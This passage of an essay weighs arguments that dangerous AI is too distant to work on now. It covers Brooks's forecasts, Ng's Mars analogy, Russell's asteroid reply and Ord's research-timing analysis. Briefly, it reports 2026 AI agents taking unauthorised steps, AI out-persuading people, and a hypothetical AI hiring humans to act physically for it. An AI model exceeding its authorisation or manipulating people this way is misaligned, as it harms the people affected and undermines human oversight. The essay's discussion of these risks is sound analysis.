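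In an interview reprinted in Luckbox magazine, Brooks gave a rule of thumb that a technology takes about thirty years to go from laboratory demonstration to practical product. His example was a vehicle that drove itself along a motorway near Munich in 1987. He also tested his forecasting methods on a past case, a new internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996. He reckoned that his methods would have predicted universal adoption by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 the system's share of traffic ranged from under 2 percent to just over 20 percent, depending on the kind of traffic.

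The entries closest to the question of AGI are these, with their position in mid-2026:

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts it as right |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
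| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of humans' existence as a six-year-old understands it | NIML | Open |

Brooks used "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas the AI systems of 2018 started afresh each time. He predicted narrow solutions to separate problems "for a long, long time to come". He said the field was less than 1 percent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, a figure he admitted making up.

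### His verdict after eight years

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his forecasts had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic, as he had already suspected in 2023. For example, some readers called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, with one quarter not yet counted. He had also hoped for a laboratory robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house by about 2025, but nobody had shown one.

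Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks dropped the long tables because few of the remaining dates were close. He scored seven predictions early because he had decided that the events could not happen in time to prove him wrong. That left 19 open: nine about cars, seven about robotics and AI, and three about spaceflight. Five of the 19 are marked NIML ("not in my lifetime").

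Most of Brooks's misses, as he scores them, support his general view that technology takes longer than people think. But SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, did not fit that view. He had not foreseen that Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before he made his list, would reach 582 launches by the end of 2025. When he asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming, he answered "No and yes". He had predicted that something new would take over from deep learning in 2023 at the earliest, and that researchers would already have published the key idea. He did not know it would be LLMs, and he called himself lucky with the date.

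Even the "yes" is generous, because an LLM is a deep learning system, as Brooks acknowledges when he describes LLMs as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. So nothing literally "beyond deep learning" has arrived. In the comments under the 2018 post, a reader objected that deep learning was not going away, and Brooks replied that he meant only that the excitement would move on to a new "poster child" for AI. This is a reasonable defence, and on that reading he was right, but he had predicted a change in fashion rather than in what machines could do.

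### How good a test the scores are

Some of the entries are easy to check, such as those on the electric share of car sales and the number of cities with driverless taxis. The entries about minds are much vaguer. Brooks wrote beside the mouse entry that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it, and the January 2026 table added nothing to that comment. The dog entry depends on how a robot "seems". One reader pointed out in 2018 that this wording would let developers take short cuts, and thought people might have pet-like robots within five years. The entry about a six-year-old requires a robot to have "any real idea" of human existence, and two people watching the same robot could disagree about whether it did.

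The labels also favour a pessimist. Brooks explained in an earlier scorecard that a NET prediction is correct if the event has not happened before the stated year, so he can be right about "NET 2048" even if the event never happens. Only five of the 14 rows on robotics and AI contain a BY date, which would be wrong if the event happened later or never. Three of those five concern what academics and journalists would say about deep learning, one concerns the next big thing, and one concerns robot hands, a prediction to which he added "I hope!"

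"No earlier than" (NET) predictions are the right kind for the too-far-off argument, which requires only that dangerous AI will not come early. They are also informative, and useful for planning, when other people expect something sooner. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that the next year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Brooks answered that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. Tesla's paid taxis in Austin still carried human safety monitors in December 2025.

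Brooks has a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened early but people are quietly helping. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests for a person to confirm this, and that it had fallen behind on those requests. It also pays gig workers around $20 to deal with stuck cars, for instance by shutting a door a passenger left open.

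The label is fair to the original forecasts, because the companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But it could let a forecaster explain away almost any success. Brooks guards against this to some extent. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he decided to count services with remote human helpers, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He still expected to be right, since Waymo was aiming for ten cities in 2026. A better measure would be how often the cars need help, since a car that needs advice once a week is much closer to driving itself than one that needs it every mile. Brooks has proposed using this measure to judge the industry over the next decade.

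Brooks says he has left his original predictions unchanged, but one date differs slightly. His 2018 post lists the first limited driverless taxi service as no earlier than 2022, while his 2026 table lists it as no earlier than 2021.

A larger problem is that good forecasts about robots and cars may be a poor guide to software. Six of the 14 rows concern robots, and another six concern research fashions, investors and the press. Only two, the conversational agent and the mouse, are about what software can do. Brooks has scored only the conversational agent, and he marked it strictly. The 2018 entry required long-term context and freedom from repetitive patterns. In January 2024 Brooks accepted that ChatGPT had solved the repetition but pointed out that it had no lasting memory. By 2026 he also wanted an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations",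 which was not part of the 2018 entry.

Brooks's own 2017 essay gives a reason to expect software to move faster, because a company can copy a program to millions of users at almost no cost. LLMs did move faster. Researchers published the key paper in June 2017, and ChatGPT was famous five and a half years later, by December 2022, whereas Brooks allows thirty years for turning a demonstration into a product. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he allows ten to twenty years just for a new research idea to reach a solid demonstration. He could reply that work on LLMs began decades earlier, with the first artificial neurons. But if work that early counts, the work behind the next advance may also have begun decades ago.

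Software quickly overtook a forecast in Brooks's 2017 essay. He wrote that no program understood a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he took this as a sign of how far AI was from improving its own code. By January 2026 he was praising the "real progress" of AI coding assistants, though he described coding as a narrow field.

### From 2200 to 2300

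The 2018 table has no date for AGI. Brooks gave one later that year to Martin Ford, who interviewed leading AI researchers for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). Ford asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI, and Brooks said 2200, adding that it was "just a guess". According to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, only Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were willing to give a date under their own names.

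About six months after the book came out, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was now using in talks. The 18 answers Ford collected averaged 2099, and Brooks wondered whether his own had skewed the result. Without it, the average would have been slightly earlier, at 2093.

Brooks did not explain why he had added a century to his forecast. Such a large change, made so casually, suggests that he calculated neither date. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he offered a comparison to justify his long estimates and acknowledged that he had started with the beliefs and then looked for an analogy that fitted them.

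A 50 percent date of 2200 can also leave a fair chance of AGI much sooner. If the chance were the same every year from 2018, the cumulative chance would reach about 11 percent by 2048, or about 7 percent if the 50 percent date were 2300. Brooks would probably reject the assumption of a constant yearly chance, because he thinks researchers have to solve several hard problems first, which would make AGI much less likely to arrive in the early decades than in later ones. But to make that argument he would need some idea of how long each problem will take, and he told Ford that nobody could point to how it would be done.

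Brooks's main argument in the 2019 post was that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because an AGI with human-level abilities should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, thought driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks therefore concluded that AGI must be at least that far off and probably much further.

The logic is valid if an AGI must be able to drive, but the figure of 30 to 50 years does not fit the argument well. A reader quoted another interview in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks replied that Urmson meant cars able to drive anywhere. Even so, much of the delay in replacing the world's cars comes from waiting for regulators to approve driverless cars, for sensors to become cheaper, and for owners to replace their old cars.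 These delays do not limit how soon a machine could first do the driving. The argument also fails for definitions of AGI that cover only intellectual work, since software that could do most scientific research would matter enormously even if it could not drive.

Brooks also wrote that if AGI is a long way off, we cannot say anything sensible today about its promises or threats, because the world will have changed so much by the time it arrives. In the interview Luckbox reprinted, he compared people who worry about AGI to Parisians who saw the first hot-air balloons and feared that people's souls would be sucked out. His argument supplies premise 3, which the 2014 essay lacked, but it depends on his claim that AGI is far off. If AGI might instead grow out of existing systems, people can learn something about its dangers by studying those systems.

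### The missing abilities in 2026

In 2014 Brooks listed four abilities that a malevolent machine would need and that AI lacked: having goals, explaining its answers and working out what followed from them, understanding people, and using its hands well. Each can now be compared with newer evidence.

Of these, AI has made the clearest progress in pursuing a goal. Brooks complained to Ford in 2018 that AI had no understanding of long-term goals or of "making incremental progress toward them". METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures something close to this. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August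 2025, at 214 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

These figures are less precise than they look. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far beyond that the best systems have gone. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical model, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The figures are also for tasks that a system fails half the time, and Brooks's warning about iPods applies to anyone who extrapolates the trend. But the increase from 3.5 minutes to several hours has already happened, and a 20 percent correction barely changes it.

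METR gives the AI a goal in each task, whereas Brooks was looking for a machine with its own intentions. That difference matters for malevolent AI as he defined it, but less for the danger Russell described, in which a machine does harm while pursuing an objective that people gave it. In 2026, some AI agents took steps that nobody had authorised.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Brooks had in mind, because it tests players on unfamiliar games without instructions. They have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with a harness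 that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models, and even that is a very large gain in six months. The higher score shows how much performance depends on the software around a model. In January Brooks had written that LLMs would need an extra mechanism for memory, and the gap between the two scores suggests he was right that memory is a weak point. It also suggests that engineers can partly make up for it without a new theory of intelligence. However, neither score tests for the continuous existence he expects of a mouse, which requires far more than keeping track of a game.

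Whether AI can explain itself is more open to dispute. LLMs can discuss their own answers, which the image classifiers of 2014 could not do, but a fluent explanation may be false. When Brooks asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program to a new Apple chip, it gave detailed instructions that used nonexistent functions. He argues that an LLM learns which words are likely to come next rather than facts about the world. Progress in coding suggests that LLMs can still reason usefully, at least where a computer can check the result. Brooks's argument is still a good reason not to accept a model's explanation of its own answer without checking it.

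In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks forecast that companies would have to surround LLMs with mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", most of which nobody had yet invented. He was describing a need for research on controlling AI, although he had commercial products in mind rather than catastrophe. His forecast is hard to reconcile with the view that people can do nothing useful yet.

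The most striking evidence on whether AI understands people concerns persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Brooks could fairly object that this is performance rather than competence, and that a program may win an argument without knowing what a person is. A six-year-old understands a great deal about people that would not help to raise donations. But Brooks's original concern was whether a machine could outwit people, and for that purpose its effect on them matters more than what it knows. The study is only partial evidence that a machine could do so, since persuading a willing listener is easier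 than outmanoeuvring someone who is trying to stop you.

Robot hands have improved least. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. By January 2026 he saw real progress in suction grippers, but very little in hands with fingers. He noted that humanoid robots in company videos usually pinch objects slowly between two fingers, and that a person controls the robot in all live demonstrations. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036 compared with human hands. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reported that his attack on humanoid robots caused a furore among roboticists.

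Brooks has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots. But some people who make humanoids have expressed similar doubts. The head of Weave Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that the technology was not yet good enough, and compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

Poor dexterity is a serious obstacle for a robot that helps an old person out of bed, but it may matter less for a dangerous AI system, because people can do physical tasks for it. Waymo's cars cannot shut their own doors, so the company pays someone to do it. A persuasive AI system with access to money could hire people in the same way, although they might refuse or notice what they were helping to do.

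## Overpopulation on Mars and the approaching asteroid

Brooks mostly tried to show that dangerous AI is far off, while Andrew Ng was more interested in whether a researcher can do anything about it today. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a journalist asked him about the dangers that Musk and Hawking saw in AI. Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

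He explained that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and that the colony might become so crowded and polluted that people died. If someone then asked how he could fail to care about them, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

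Ng was therefore basing premise 3, that nothing useful can be done yet, on premise 1, that the danger is very distant. The claim was modest in this form, because he was explaining why one engineer had chosen other work. He broadened it a year later at a conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying that "worrying about killer robots today" is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The broader claim is harder to defend, since worrying takes much less effort than a research career and may lead someone to look for useful work.

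The interviewer also asked whether Ng expected sentient AI within 40 years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, which, as the interviewer noted, did not answer the question. Ng argued that programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. That is a fair inference, but a machine does not have to learn as people do to become dangerous.

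### Russell's asteroid

Russell replied to the comparison in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to act. A worldwide emergency project would begin at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. The right time to start depends on how long the work might take as well as on when the danger will arrive.

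Nobody understands the risk from AI as well as the asteroid risk in Russell's example. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know roughly how to push it off course. Ng could reply that nobody has detected a comparable threat from AI or knows what would prevent one. But the example still supports Russell's point, which is only that being decades away doesn't mean a threat can wait.

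Russell also thought the Mars comparison misleading. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good answer to the suggestion that worrying about AI is silly, but it does not show that the research is needed now, because planners whose first rocket would leave in 300 years could reasonably put off designing the air supply.

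*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction to Bostrom's ideas, puts numbers on the Mars comparison. It assumes that 100 colonists double in number every twenty years, that Mars can support 10 billion people, and that nobody worries until the planet is three-quarters full. The FAQ calculates that the colonists would reach that point after 458 years and run out of room after 464. Its arithmetic is slightly wrong, since those assumptions give about 523 and 532 years, but the colonists would still let more than five centuries pass and leave themselves about eight years to prepare. Real colonists could see the problem coming by counting themselves. That is harder with superintelligent AI because there is no agreed way to measure how close it is.

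MIRI gave a hypothetical example in which AGI arrives in 200 years and safe AGI in 250, and it also gave a reason to expect safety to arrive after capability. It quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that researchers usually build a new capability before they work on making it secure. Security is not an interesting question until the capability exists, and it costs money without adding anything a customer can see.

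Fisher's explanation partly supports Ng, because researchers may also wait until a capability exists to learn what they have to secure. MIRI's counterexample was cryptography, where people were already preparing codes that could withstand quantum computers. That early work was useful, but cryptographers had the unusual advantage of knowing which mathematical problems a large quantum computer could solve, and nobody has such an exact description of AGI.

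### The chance of being late

Since nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, the decision about when to start research has to use probabilities. Let *T* be the number of years until it arrives, *s* the number of years before research starts, and *L* the number of years the research takes. The solution is ready after *s* + *L* years, so the chance of being late is P(*T* < *s* + *L*).

Suppose the research starts *s* years from now and takes *L* = 25 years, and the chance of dangerous AI arriving is the same in every year. If AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within *M* years (the median), the chance that it arrives before the research is finished is 1 − 2^(−(*s* + *L*)/*M*). The table compares starting now with starting in 20 years. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how long the research would take and a constant yearly chance is only the simplest assumption.

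| Belief about when dangerous AI arrives | Late if work starts now | Late if work starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 300 years | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Median of 24 years | 51% | 73% |
| Certainly not within 200 years | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, even with a median estimate of 300 years, which sounds firmly sceptical, waiting raises the chance of being late from about one in eighteen to one in ten. With a median of 24 years, waiting adds about 21 percentage points, and even an immediate start would be too late about half the time. That is a reason to look for quicker, less complete solutions as well as to hurry.

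In the last row, "centuries" is a guaranteed minimum. If dangerous AI certainly cannot arrive for 200 years, people can wait up to 175 years to begin a 25-year project and still finish in time. The sceptics in the first and last rows might both say that AGI is centuries away, but only the one in the last row has a good reason to do nothing for now. They disagree about the early tail, meaning the probability that dangerous AI arrives in the next few decades.

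Ng said he did not know whether the danger was hundreds or thousands of years away, so the only uncertainty he admitted was about late dates. Brooks gave Ford 2200 as a 50 percent date, meaning he thought an earlier date was as likely as a later one. Neither offered evidence for an earliest possible date.

The formula treats every failure alike, but research that finishes a year late may still do most of its good, and finishing late does not make a catastrophe certain. Anyone who thinks advanced AI would probably turn out well without special effort would need to multiply these figures by a small number.

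### The case for waiting

The calculation also assumes a lead time of 25 years whenever research begins, which is unfair to people who want to wait, since they can argue that later researchers would work faster. If waiting 20 years cut the lead time from 25 years to 5, the solution would be ready on the same date with a fifth of the work. But waiting delays the solution unless each year of waiting saves at least a year of research.

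The philosopher Toby Ord, who believes the risks are serious, wrote one of the most careful analyses of this question, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). It covers risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Ord calls the main reason for waiting nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers would also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

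Researchers may also learn from failures along the way. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expects AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this will not necessarily happen with a runaway system. Both may be right, because small failures help only if they have the same cause as the large one and come early enough.

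Money is another reason to wait. Ord pointed out that a return of a few percent a year after inflation would let a fund buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. At 3 percent a year, money doubles in about 23 years and grows nineteenfold in a century. The number of donors can grow much faster. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* roughly estimates that funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, grew by 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, a rate at which it would double in a little over two years.

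Even so, the Center on Long-Term Risk concluded from its model that donors should probably be spending more now. This conclusion is less persuasive to a sceptic because the Center was writing when the possibility of AGI within ten years was already a concern. But saving also has risks. The paper named the FTX Foundation as an important funder, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. And if a problem has to be solved in many consecutive steps, a larger budget later may not make up for the lost years.

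### Which work to do early

Ord's answer to nearsightedness is to put different kinds of work at different times. He thought three kinds were more valuable early:

- Course setting means working out which problems matter and changing direction. It is worth more early because a mistake gets more expensive the longer people continue with it.
- Self-improvement includes education, better organisation and political influence. Someone who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than someone who gets one at 50.
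- Growth means work that produces more workers or money later. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work.

Ord estimated that work on growth or course setting might be ten times as valuable now as later. Combined with his estimate for specific research, this would make the choice of early work matter a great deal. A young person worried about AI in 2014 might have done better to recruit colleagues or study the problem's outline than to design a safety mechanism. These were rough guesses, which Ord called plausible. He also warned that a movement that grew too quickly might lose its original values or collapse.

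Ord saw one reason to start technical research early, which he called serial depth. Deep research may have to be done in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, no matter how many people work on it. He was least certain about this effect, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years. The lead-time argument depends heavily on serial depth, because if a thousand researchers could do in two years what ten would do in two centuries, there would be little need to start early.

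His conclusion is therefore close to premise 3 for technical research but far from it for other kinds of work. Even for technical research, he allowed exceptions. Early projects might show whether the risk was credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics, or give a movement something concrete to support. If research waited for the ideal moment, there might be nobody trained to do it.

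Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted much of this but added a reason to do technical work early. If AGI arrives in 15 years, only people who are working on its safety now or will begin soon can help, whereas if it arrives in 60, many others will have had time to contribute. An extra year of work should do more good when less has been done, so early scenarios may deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify.

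He compared two cases, AGI within 20 years ("soon") and AGI 20 to 70 years away ("later"). In his model, the value of an extra unit of work on the soon case, divided by its value on the later case, is the product of three ratios:

(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (usefulness of today's work for soon ÷ usefulness for later) × (total work that later will receive ÷ total work that soon will receive)

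The last ratio follows from the assumption that, when a problem's difficulty is almost completely unknown, each doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher-year is worth a hundred times more at 10 than at 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, and their product is 3.3. On those figures, extra work aimed at AGI arriving soon was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at a later arrival, even though an early arrival was much less likely. He then tried the opposite extreme, in which work done today keeps attracting more work in the future. That model favoured the later case by about three to two. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

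The results depend heavily on the estimates. Multiplying the lowest answers for each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. Everyone who supplied estimates also worked at an institute devoted to such risks.

He also left out the possibility that AGI would take more than 70 years, reasoning that current work would probably matter less in that case. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year and the median is 300 years, the probability that it takes more than 70 years is 85 percent. A sceptic therefore can't use the model to decide how much to spend on AI safety as a whole, but can use it to help choose a project. If early work matters mainly in the unlikely event that AGI comes soon, the project should be one that would help in that event.

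Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought. He forecast when AI would be able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and would already be doubling the pace of scientific progress. His median was 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years away. He recommended that governments and universities do more to prepare for early arrival, but worried that people who already specialised in the subject were neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He put the chance of such AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project would keep about 80 percent of its expected value.

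### Waiting for a signal

Posner, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report, advises gathering information first, which is more attractive than either doing nothing or starting a large programme at once. A small group could study how AI is developing, what might go wrong and how long a solution would take. If the danger turned out to be remote, little money would have been lost. Ord's exception for research that tests whether a risk is credible is nearly the same advice. But Posner's plan needs a rule for when to stop gathering information and start work on a solution, and that rule works only if the signal to start comes early enough to finish the research before the danger arrives.

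*Superintelligence FAQ* shows how much the case for waiting depends on the speed of progress. In its slow scenario, AI reaches the level of an average person in 2070 and of Einstein in 2120. People would have 50 years to test the machines and build institutions around them, and the FAQ agrees that planning decades earlier would have little point. It then argues that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a rat and a chimpanzee, and adjusts the scale to match. AI now passes the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and is far beyond both by 2060. If preparation takes 25 years, waiting to start until AI reaches average human ability is safe in the slow scenario and disastrous in the faster one. The dates are invented, but they show why someone who expects slow progress can reasonably be more patient.

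Yudkowsky thinks no clear signal will come. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

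Yudkowsky explains that people do not want to look frightened of something harmless, so they glance at one another, and everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but it lets people leave without embarrassment. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm, and that many who say they will act when it is closer are really waiting for permission. According to a passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who will not act on uncertain evidence will at best act when it is "too late to help much". Cotton-Barratt had noticed a similar pressure in research, where few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

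The experiment shows that people can ignore an immediate danger when others do, but not that experts would ignore strong evidence about AI for years. Yudkowsky also claimed that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists in the field. He relied on remembered cases, which have the same weakness as the story of Rutherford and Szilard. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

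A commenter on his essay made a better argument for his conclusion. Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need 20 more. That estimate is correct each time, but it gives you no warning that the 1 is about to come up. The constant yearly chance in the table works the same way, because the median stays 24 years away until the day AGI arrives. Real research gives more clues than a die does, so some warning is likely, but it may not be early enough or clear enough for people to agree on it.

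Ord gives a reason to doubt that experts will agree that AGI is near. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but as they climb into it they notice only a gradual haze and cannot say when they entered. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing AI should already count as AGI. Ord would set a slightly higher standard, but he thought the question was open to debate. Waiting for experts to agree that AGI is near is a poor plan if they cannot agree whether it has arrived.

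A sceptic could avoid some of this trouble by naming a signal in advance. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers what would alarm them and what they were confident would not happen within a given number of years. Another had long thought that a computer becoming champion at the board game Go would be a late warning, and became far more worried when that happened in 2016. That was only one person's signal, but a published list of signals would make it harder to explain away each event as it happened.

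Yudkowsky similarly borrowed an example from Russell in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. He argued that anyone who said nothing could be done yet should have a schedule of what people should do and when they should begin. As a test, he also proposed that researchers who could think of no useful safety work spend two timed hours sincerely trying. Ng's statement that he did not know how to work on the problem productively would be more persuasive if he had described such an attempt.

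### Discounting distant losses

A sceptic can accept the argument about lead times and still say that distant harms should count for less. Economists often discount future losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 percent, a loss 100 years away counts for about 5 percent (1/1.03¹⁰⁰) as much as the same loss today, and a loss 300 years away for about 0.014 percent.

Discounting the future makes sense for money. A fund that earns 3 percent a year and will need a million dollars in a century can set aside about $52,000 today. Future people may also be richer, so a given sum would matter less to them. Discounting lives is much harder to justify. At 3 percent, one death today outweighs 19 deaths a century from now, although the later victims will lose just as much. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less merely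 because they are later.

Refusing to discount future lives also has awkward results. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so their interests could outweigh almost any sacrifice by the present generation. If money grows at 3 percent a year and a life saved later counts as much as one saved now, a charity whose costs stay the same could save 19 times as many lives by waiting a century. By the same reasoning, it should then wait another century. One response is that charities, and even civilisations, may not last that long. Cotton-Barratt considered it legitimate to give a later risk less weight because people may not be around to face it. But a 0.1 percent yearly chance of people dying out would reduce the weight of a loss in 100 years by only about a tenth.

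Even at the full 3 percent discount rate, the conclusion depends on the chance that AGI arrives early. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly 300 years, discounting would make a catastrophe then almost irrelevant to decisions today. If AGI instead has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median of 300 years, the discounted loss is about 7 percent of what it would be if the catastrophe happened now. About four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that AGI arrives within 50 years. Discounting therefore gives sceptics little reason to ignore the danger unless they can rule out AGI in the early decades. Since the loss might include everyone alive, even a small percentage of it would be very large.

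### Present harms and scarce attention

Time and attention given to a distant danger are not available for anything else. In the 2015 interview, Ng said a more pressing problem was that machines might displace workers in many fields faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Nordmann and Dennett made a similar complaint about scarce attention in more general terms. But a society can assign a few hundred people to a remote danger without abandoning the near ones.

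Societies do sometimes prepare for dangers that are not imminent, as asteroid defence shows. In 2022, after years of preparation and at a cost of more than $300 million, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that was not threatening the Earth, and changed its orbit. Few people complained that this distracted from poverty or disease. The comparison cannot show how much to spend on AI, because astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids, estimate their number and easily recognise a successful test, all of which is harder to do for the risks of superintelligent AI.

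The Distraction Argument became prominent in 2023, when political leaders began to discuss extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate treats risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

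Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different dangers.

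Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about existential ones. Their concern about present harms remained high even after they read headlines about catastrophe. Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems. She probably did not want to flatter people who fear extinction, since she called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result but objects to that phrase.

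This is good evidence against the idea that headlines about extinction use up a fixed amount of worry. But the study measured what members of the public said soon after reading a headline. Ministers have limited time for AI and foundations have limited budgets, so either could neglect present harms even if the public still cared about them. Testing that would require comparing how governments and funders divided their time and money before and after existential risk became a popular subject.

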